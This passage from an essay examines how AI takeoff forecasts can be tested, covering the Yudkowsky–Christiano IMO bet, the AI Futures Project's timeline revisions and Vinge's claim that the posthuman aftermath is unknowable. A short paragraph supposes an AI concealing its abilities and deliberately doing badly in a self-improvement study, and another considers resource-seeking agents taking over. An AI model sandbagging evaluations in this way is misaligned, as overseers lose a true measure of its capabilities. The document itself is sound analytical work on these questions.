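None of these measurements would reveal a hard takeoff in advance, but evidence about its mechanism might. Yudkowsky argued about such evidence in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected the first extremely powerful AI to follow slightly weaker systems that had already transformed the world. Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95 per cent of the technology often has far less than 95 per cent of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's design but can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

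Christiano argued that evolution had not selected apes for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make AI more useful at every step, so AI's usefulness should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this showed why AI might differ from apes, but not that it would. He seems right that human evolution proves large jumps are possible, but it is a single case and involved no engineers.

A longer list of inventions could show how often technologies jump. In a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned how much such a list would help. He argued that an algorithm that reasons about science as well as people do, without enormous computing power, is either within reach or not, and that the usual low impact of innovations doesn't change which is true. Until someone finds out, though, the frequency of past jumps is a reasonable starting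 point. If 5 inventions in 100 had produced a large jump, a forecaster who knew nothing else could start with a 5 per cent chance that AI will produce one, and then look for features that AI shares with those five.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest checking arguments from historical patterns by asking whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They apply this to Robin Hanson's series of growth eras. A different climate could have changed when farming began, and industry might have come later if Europe had lacked coal. If the dates were partly accidents, they are a poor guide to when the next era will begin. Moore's law would more likely have survived such changes, at least in a world with free markets.

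The best evidence about the mechanism would come from watching the cause of a jump instead of its effect, as Fermi did with the Chicago pile. Yudkowsky pointed out that the pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, yet it produced hardly any power. The neutrons gave more warning because their totals show how close the threshold is. When each neutron produces an average of 0.9 new ones (k = 0.9), one neutron from outside leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The total is 100 when k is 0.99 and has no limit when k is 1.

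The corresponding quantity in AI research would be how much further improvement each improvement lets an AI find. Researchers would have warning if it rose slowly from 0.5 to 0.9, even though overall progress looked ordinary, but they would have none if a new design took it from 0.5 to 2 in one step. Yudkowsky thinks such designs may exist.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

In the same exchange, the two men discussed Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything the world economy has sustained. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

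These predictions are very different, but they are hard to bet on because if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to collect. Christiano suggested paying him shortly before the end, for example if the economy grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. But Yudkowsky did not expect to see such a year. For the near term, both men were inclined to extrapolate existing trends, so they mostly expected the same things.

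They did find one disagreement that would resolve soon. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which the world's best school pupils try to solve six hard problems over two days. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the terms:

- *Gold medal.* Christiano gave 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky 16 per cent, to an AI built before the contest being able to win gold under its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025.
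- *Hardest problem.* Christiano gave 4 per cent to such an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky made no forecast.

An existing challenge for AI at the IMO also required developers to release the system publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky excluded that requirement because he was forecasting what AI could do rather than what companies would release.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's account that the system worked through that year's problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

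The forecast about the hardest problem shows how much the wording can matter. Christiano's rule usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, but it counted problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Problem 3 therefore counted in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither company's system solved it.

A gold gives a likelihood ratio of 0.16 to 0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Without a gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano had more to lose because his prediction was more confident. He at first suggested that people who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold. A commenter objected that this was far too strong for a forecast neither man had studied carefully, and Christiano agreed that a much smaller change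 would be reasonable.

He had also written down how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. To him, a gold would suggest that progress depended more on bursts of engineering effort than on smoothly growing machine learning. Yet OpenAI said it had not used a narrow method designed for the task. If so, the gold came partly from the general progress that he had expected to be too slow, which supports transformative AI arriving earlier more clearly than it supports a hard takeoff.

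Christiano warned beforehand that the result would have little bearing on deep questions about intelligence or on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because companies had invested little in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for things that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days". After the result, one reader admitted losing track of which models had produced the disagreement.

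The exercise was still worth doing, because two people with very different views of the future stated probabilities in advance and one conceded. But one such bet gives a ratio of 2 to 1. Ten independent bets of the same kind, all won by the same person, would give a ratio of about 1,000 to 1.

### The record of AI forecasts

Armstrong and colleagues examined how AI forecasts had fared up to 2014. Predicted dates varied enormously and showed no sign of converging, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Forecasters' credentials could be a poor guide to accuracy. Leading researchers helped found the field at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, but their plans proved wildly optimistic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom many researchers disliked, was right about many of the obstacles.

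Armstrong and colleagues also had volunteers assess Ray Kurzweil's predictions from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate, which is a reason to have someone other than the forecaster grade predictions.

Members of the AI Futures Project have graded their own predictions in more detail than most forecasters do. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 per cent, but they considered that method worse. By July, later data had raised their estimate to about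 75 per cent.

The AI Futures Project's worst miss was on public attention to AI, which it had measured with a particular survey. In August it wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A different measure might have been better, but switching after seeing the result would not test the original prediction.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, estimates based on METR's tests gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario's figures were over 100 times too high for both companies. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. A scenario can therefore look nearly on schedule on benchmarks but far behind on ordinary research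 tasks.

### Learning or rescue?

The project has also published the history of its members' forecasts. The table shows the dates by which two of them gave AI an even chance of matching the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The forecasts made up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) subsequently reported.

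| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Forecasters ought to change their minds when they get new evidence, so a date that moves this often isn't necessarily worthless. A forecast that never moved would be more suspicious. The reasons for the changes are more informative than their number.

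Lifland brought his forecast date forward in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two standard tests. He learned from a measurable prediction that had failed, and changed the view behind it. He could not later remember exactly why he had moved his date from 2050 to 2038, so nobody can assess that revision. Greenblatt's revision in 2025 is a clear case of learning that progress was slower than it might have been. He had taken seriously the arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought AI to eight-hour tasks by August. AI did not reach that level by then, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual.

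One change in April 2026 was less clear. The project was forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had assumed that this would require AI to complete tasks about three years long with 80 per cent reliability. After a new model impressed him, he reduced the requirement to one year. He may have been right, but his new evidence was only an impression, and reducing the requirement brings the forecast date forward even if the measurements stay the same.

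In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. The project's fuller model gave similar dates whether it relied on coding speed, task length or revenue. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

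Their August forecasts differ enough to test against each other. Kokotajlo put the chance of an automated coder by April 2030 at 90 per cent, while Lifland put it at slightly more than 50 per cent. If none exists by then, the likelihood ratio will be nearly 5 to 1 in Lifland's favour.

The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under the forecasters' model. Lifland and colleagues estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is now accelerating progress as much as *AI 2027* projected for five months later. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI good enough that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect such a researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that outperforms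 top experts across the board before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

This revision looks more like learning from evidence than an attempt to protect the old claim by making it vaguer or pushing its deadline further away. The forecasters admitted a large error, and their new dates are close enough that they could soon be proved wrong. In 2025, when progress seemed slow, they had also moved their dates later.

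But Lifland and colleagues have not learned why their model failed. They considered several explanations and could not reach strong conclusions. They still used the model for one of the new forecasts, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress as much as METR's report implied. Those histories gave a date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The model had given that speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance, so fewer than 40 in every 1,000 histories would pass the filter, and those may be unusual in other ways. When the forecasters also required a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to the middle of 2028 and deserve more weight, although most depend on the same recent acceleration.

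### Barring a slowdown

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments restrict the training of new models in the spring of 2027 and no superhuman researcher arrives that year, the forecast will not have failed, because its condition was not met. But if the researcher arrives despite the restrictions, the forecast's defenders will probably still claim a success.

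If one forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of arrival in 2027 without a slowdown and another gives 30 per cent, a year with neither a slowdown nor an arrival produces a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.2, or 3.5 to 1, in favour of the second. If there is a slowdown, neither forecast applies, so the outcome can't be used to compare them. Governments are most likely to intervene when AI seems close to a dangerous threshold, so the test may be unavailable just when it would have been most informative.

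The condition is reasonable. Vinge made an exception for catastrophes, and Loosemore and Goertzel needed to assume that nobody would hold AI back. Stating such a condition in advance is much better than adding it after a miss. But until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its dates allowed for slowdowns. Its documents implied that they did, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. The older dates in the table are therefore harder to score than they look.

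Lifland and colleagues are also calling for the slowdown that would void their forecast. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They can honestly do both, just as a doctor can predict a heart attack unless a patient stops smoking and hope that the patient stops. But the doctor can point to thousands of other patients who kept smoking, while a forecast about AI companies carrying on as before can't be checked if they slow down, because there is no second world to observe.

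To keep the forecast testable, its authors could define a substantial slowdown now, for example as a one-third cut in the leading companies' training compute lasting at least six months. They could then publish a second set of dates for that case, using their August model, which already simulates how restrictions on compute would affect progress.

### Experiments small enough to repeat

The decisive experiment would be to give a seed AGI a laboratory and leave it to improve itself. Researchers probably can't do this yet, because no such machine seems to exist. If the experiment failed, a defender could still deny that the machine was a real seed AGI. A success would change the world too much for anyone to repeat the trial, and it might be the last experiment that people controlled. Sealing the laboratory would be safer, but it would cut the machine off from the money, chips and outside help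 that a real takeoff might depend on.

Small studies could test parts of the mechanism. A laboratory might take an AI agent that writes software and let it improve its own tools and instructions, while the underlying model and the compute stay fixed. In one group, the original agent would make every round of improvements, while in the other, each improved agent would make the next round. Any difference between the groups would come from feedback, because both would face the same problem of ideas running out.

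Suppose the original agent finds improvements of 20, 14 and 10 per cent in three successive rounds. If the self-improving agents found 20, 17 and 15 per cent, feedback would be helping, but not enough to offset diminishing returns. Gains of 20, 23 and 27 per cent would show the feedback loop strengthening, at least for a while. Researchers could repeat the study on hundreds of tasks to find out how often each pattern occurred, but nobody can repeat an intelligence explosion in this way.

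They could also repeat it with models of increasing ability. If the strength of the feedback rose gradually from each model to the next, they could estimate when it might pass the threshold. If it stayed near zero in four models and jumped in the fifth, a hard takeoff would become more plausible, even if little else had changed that year. Such evidence could distinguish a hard takeoff from levelling off before either happened.

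The results might not carry over to the largest systems. Davidson notes that much progress may depend on methods that work only at a larger scale, and a study on fixed compute would never find those. Better tools can also improve an agent only so far while its underlying model stays the same, so if the loop's gains faded, the cause might be the limits of its tools rather than of AI research.

In 2021 Yudkowsky raised the possibility that an AI able to hide most of what it was doing would conceal its abilities until it could hide everything. Such an AI would deliberately do badly in the study. Researchers could compare its results with its performance in ordinary work, where it would lose more by holding back, but a sufficiently careful AI would hold back there too.

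## Can anything be known about life after the transition?

Someone could correctly forecast when a takeoff will happen and how fast it will run without having any idea what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge often said that nobody could have any idea, but he worded this in several ways that make quite different claims.

### The wall and the flatworm

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once extrapolated millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. By 2005 Vinge had softened this to "intrinsically less knowable", but two years later he called events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

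A wall hides what is behind it only until someone gets past, whereas a flatworm does not understand opera even during the performance. The three phrases suggest three readings of Vinge's claim:

| Reading | Nearest wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to predict | "Intrinsically less knowable" | Forecasts of the aftermath that do as well as forecasts of an ordinary decade |
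| Impossible to predict beforehand | "An opaque wall" | Forecasts made beforehand that do clearly better than guessing |
| Impossible for humans ever to understand | Opera to a flatworm | People who study the posthuman world and explain it well enough to predict what happens next |

Vinge never settled on one of these readings. He told Blaschke in an interview that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he thought he was more inclined than most people to believe that nobody can see past the singularity. A defender who can choose a reading afterwards can always find one that fits.

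In his 1993 essay, Vinge also made several claims about life after the transition. He expected posthuman minds to exchange information much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He called these essential features of the singularity, so he can hardly have meant that people can know nothing about it.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, which comes from speed alone, from strong superhumanity, which also requires a better kind of mind. To illustrate the weak kind, he imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years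 of dog life.

A weakly superhuman mind would be hard to predict, but people could understand it. Vinge guessed that it would burn out after a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, it would do more than 57,000 years of thinking in three weeks. No team of historians could read a full record of those thoughts, but they could understand any page they chose.

The flatworm comparison therefore depends on strong superhumanity. The dog example shows that speed does not turn one kind of mind into another, but not that any mind could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's, or that we would fail to understand it. Even the merging minds are strange but comprehensible, because people can draw conclusions from the description. For example, a court could not easily punish someone who had merged with nine innocent people since committing the crime.

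### Tomorrow's knowledge

Popper gave a reason to think that even a future without superhuman minds is partly closed to prediction. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, quotes the argument from the preface he wrote in 1957 for *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
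3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. According to the reconstruction in Mises Wire, anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. A physicist in 1850 who could write out the general theory of relativity would have discovered it then. Popper found this convincing but did not consider it a logical proof. His later book *The Open Universe* offered one, arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either.

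Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of future discoveries, but people can often predict rates and limits without knowing that content. A drug company can estimate how many new drugs a given budget will produce without knowing their formulas, and a physicist can say that no engine will ever produce more energy than it uses. Popper allowed conditional predictions, such as those economists use to test their theories, and said that his argument excludes predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence events.

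That last qualification helps forecasters less after an intelligence explosion, since new knowledge would then influence nearly everything. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that nobody can predict the details. It does not support the idea that people could never understand them, because people can often understand a discovery once someone else has made it.

### Vinge and his critics

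For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. He noticed that these commenters objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas most earlier critics had doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine. In his replies he defended a weaker claim, that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

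Hanson criticised Vinge's frequent comparison with goldfish, arguing that they fail to understand us because they cannot reason abstractly. People can, and have sciences of the mind, so they should be able to understand the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though he still intuitively favoured the stronger claim. He had even begun to find plausible a view like Hanson's, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition, drawn from a vast amount of unconscious thought. A follow-up post, *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

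Damien Sullivan, another contributor, thought a superhuman mind would differ from ours only as a large computer differs from a small one. Both can run the same programs, given enough time and memory. But a person can run a program without understanding it. Someone who worked through a billion steps of a chess program by hand, at one step a second, would finish in about 32 years and might still not know why the chosen move was good.

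Nick Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He argued that if nobody could anticipate what today's actions would lead to, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds the strong claim and also gives advice. Vinge wanted people to keep thinking about superhumans, and wrote that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death". Bostrom also thought people could predict a good deal from the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence, unless its creators made a serious mistake and gave it other values, which may be a large exception.

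Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed out that people can make useful predictions without certainty, as long as they have reason to think some outcomes more probable than others. He added that physics and computer science already rule some futures out. Vinge had suggested that any goal might be attainable after the singularity if humans could state it and measure success objectively, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. Nielsen had therefore refuted one of Vinge's ideas about life after the singularity without needing to observe it.

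Two contributors expected ordinary constraints to persist. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that most people would not take part in a singularity, and that those who did would still need power, supplies and protection from everyone else. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure. The philosopher Max More expected a superintelligence to need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms, which would keep the economy from changing overnight. Vinge hoped for a slow transition but expected a very fast one. They disagreed about how long superhumans would depend on ordinary people, and familiar economics is a reasonable guide only while that dependence lasts.

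The writer Damien Broderick relayed Anders Sandberg's complaint that talk of an unpredictable future ends discussion, as an appeal to God's will does. Vinge answered that the word "singularity" was partly meant to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. This is the mildest version of his claim, and it allows that someone might find such a model.

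In the open discussion, Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly knows almost nothing about people but flies away from them, successfully predicting the one thing that matters to it, which is that they are dangerous. Humans might likewise be able to predict whether posthumans would be dangerous without understanding anything else about them.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden agrees with Vinge that nobody can foresee what posthumans will be like, but denies that they must be incomprehensible. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) starts from the "Wide Human", the worldwide network of people and the things that depend on them and serve them, such as cities, domestic animals and toothbrushes. Roden counts a descendant of this network as posthuman if technical change has enabled it to function and reproduce outside the network, or if it descends from such a being.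 Descendants can be machines.

The definition doesn't include intelligence, so an observer could apply it without deciding what counts as superhuman. The observer would check whether machines power, repair and copy themselves without human help. But a disconnection in this sense could happen without an intelligence explosion.

Roden argues that posthumans are probably *diachronically emergent*, meaning that they would result from a process whose outcome people can learn only by letting it run. He reasons that only a working prototype can show for certain that a technology is feasible. By the time someone has built one, the disconnection may be about to begin.

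This standard is too strict. Fermi had good reason to expect a chain reaction before his pile produced one. Roden infers from the lack of a *sure* demonstration that there are no reliable grounds, but a forecaster can have reliable grounds without being sure.

He is more optimistic about what people could learn later. Once they had observed one disconnection, they could predict similar ones from similar causes. He also rejects the idea of a fixed human essence, and so concludes that there is no fixed set of things humans can never understand. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

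But people have practical limits even if they have no essence. Someone who lives for eighty years and can hold only a few ideas in mind at once may never follow certain thoughts. If go-betweens need heavily altered brains, defenders of the flatworm comparison can reply that the go-betweens are no longer human. The dispute then depends partly on who counts as human, and observing posthumans would not settle that.

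Roden concludes that people who want to judge posthuman life have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. He accepts that some disconnections could be very bad for humans, so trying this would be dangerous.

### Limits, competition and unbuilt machines

People can reason about some aspects of life after the transition without foreseeing any discoveries. Physical limits are the clearest example. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have strong reasons to think that nobody will ever do either. Another example, given by Nielsen, is the 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only physics that had been standard since the 1920s, so people may be able to find more limits on posthumans without any new physics.

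There may also be a limit on intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of games of noughts and crosses. Nobody there could be more intelligent than a player with a perfect strategy, which is easy to learn. For the real world, Hutter uses a measure that averages an agent's expected performance over all possible environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and one theoretical agent has the highest score. Nobody knows where people fall on this scale. If people are already near the top, posthumans might be more intelligent but still comprehensible to us. Hutter doubts that people are so close to the maximum but cannot rule it out.

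Economics and evolution support conditional claims about software agents, even without an understanding of the agents' thoughts. Hutter expects software agents to compete for limited computing power. Those that try to acquire more of it will spread and soon make up most of the population. Suppose 1 per cent of the agents initially seek resources and double in number every year, while the rest increase by half each year. The resource-seekers will make up half the population after 16 years and 99 per cent after 32.

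The calculation assumes that there are many agents, resources are scarce and copies keep the original's goals. In Hanson's collection, Yudkowsky questioned whether there would be limited resources, conflicting goals or even more than one agent. Hutter also accepts that a single mind, or a tightly regulated society, would develop quite differently. The conditional claim is well supported, but no one knows whether its conditions will hold.

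The engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the term *exploratory engineering* for analyzing machines that known science permits but nobody can yet build. Engineers cannot test such a machine, so they simulate it in detail and ask other experts to look for mistakes. A sound design sets a minimum for what more capable builders could achieve. Critics reply that a consistent design is no evidence that anyone can find a way to build it.

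In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke similarly calculated that three stations about 36,000 kilometres above the equator could relay radio signals around the world. Satellites now do this from the same height. Clarke also expected crews to live on the stations, but the satellites need none because later electronics could run for years without repair. This fits Popper's argument, since the relay calculation followed from known physics, while the need for crews depended on later inventions.

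| Method | A claim it could support | A claim it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Posthumans will not send messages faster than light | Posthumans will want to contact other civilisations |
| Economics and evolution | If many agents compete for scarce computing power and copies keep their goals, those that seek more of it will spread | There will be many agents and not just one |
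| Exploratory engineering | A spacecraft of a certain design could reach another star | Posthumans will build that spacecraft |

### Insiders and outsiders

Hutter also considers who could observe an explosion. He distinguishes insiders, the software minds that take part, from outsiders, the ordinary humans who watch.

In one case, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. At first, outsiders can record what happens inside and replay it slowly. If events inside run a thousand times faster than normal, a day's recording takes almost three years to watch, so the outsiders fall further behind. Eventually their recorders can't keep up, and the outsiders can measure only coarse properties such as heat, which Hutter doubts they would still connect with intelligence. In the other case, the insiders take over more and more matter, and outsiders have to compete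 with them for it or flee.

The insiders might not notice an explosion either. If extra computing power speeds up their minds and their surroundings equally, they only see the outside world slow down. If the extra power instead creates more minds of the same ability, the society grows but no individual becomes more intelligent. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, and asks whether one would then have happened.

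Outsiders could probably observe more than he allows, because some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, they could ask for the two prime factors of a certain thousand-digit number. They may be unable to find the factors, but any laptop can check the answer. They could measure the insiders' growing ability by setting harder and harder problems of this kind, without following the insiders' thoughts. This works only while the insiders are willing to answer, and only for problems that outsiders can state.

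Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so an advanced society might look like noise from outside. Looking like noise would not show that people could never understand it, since an ordinary compressed file also looks like noise to someone without the program that opens it.

### Could the prediction of unpredictability fail?

Some claims about the aftermath may be testable only by observers who do not exist yet. Forecasts of the climate in 2150 are testable in the same way, but after an intelligence explosion the only competent judges may be posthumans. Vinge suspected that posthumans would have no lasting, separate self. They could presumably check this, but unaltered humans might not understand the answer, and nobody can use it to make decisions today. People can test the premises behind such claims now. For example, they could let simple programs compete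 for computing power and see whether the ones that seek resources take over.

Vinge's claim that the aftermath is unknowable is a prediction about the aftermath, and it could fail. If it means that people can know nothing about that period, the light-speed limit on signals already counts strongly against it, because we expect that limit to still hold. A defender would therefore have to restrict the claim to things the transition might change, such as how many separate minds exist, who owns the land, and whether unaltered humans still govern any country.

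Suppose forecasters now write down answers to forty questions of this kind, each with four possible answers. Guessing would get about ten right. If the forecasters got 25 right, it would be very hard to maintain that nobody could predict the aftermath. If they got only ten right, the result would support Vinge a little, but the forecasters might simply have been bad at their job. One clear success would refute the claim that nobody *can* predict the aftermath, and one clear case of a human understanding posthumans would refute the claim that humans never will.

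To support the milder claim, that the aftermath is harder to predict than earlier periods, the same forecasters would also have to answer forty similar questions about an ordinary decade, and do worse on the aftermath. Even that result would not show that superhuman minds were the reason. Humans built the industrial Britain of 1850, yet a forecaster in 1750 would probably have done badly on questions about it.
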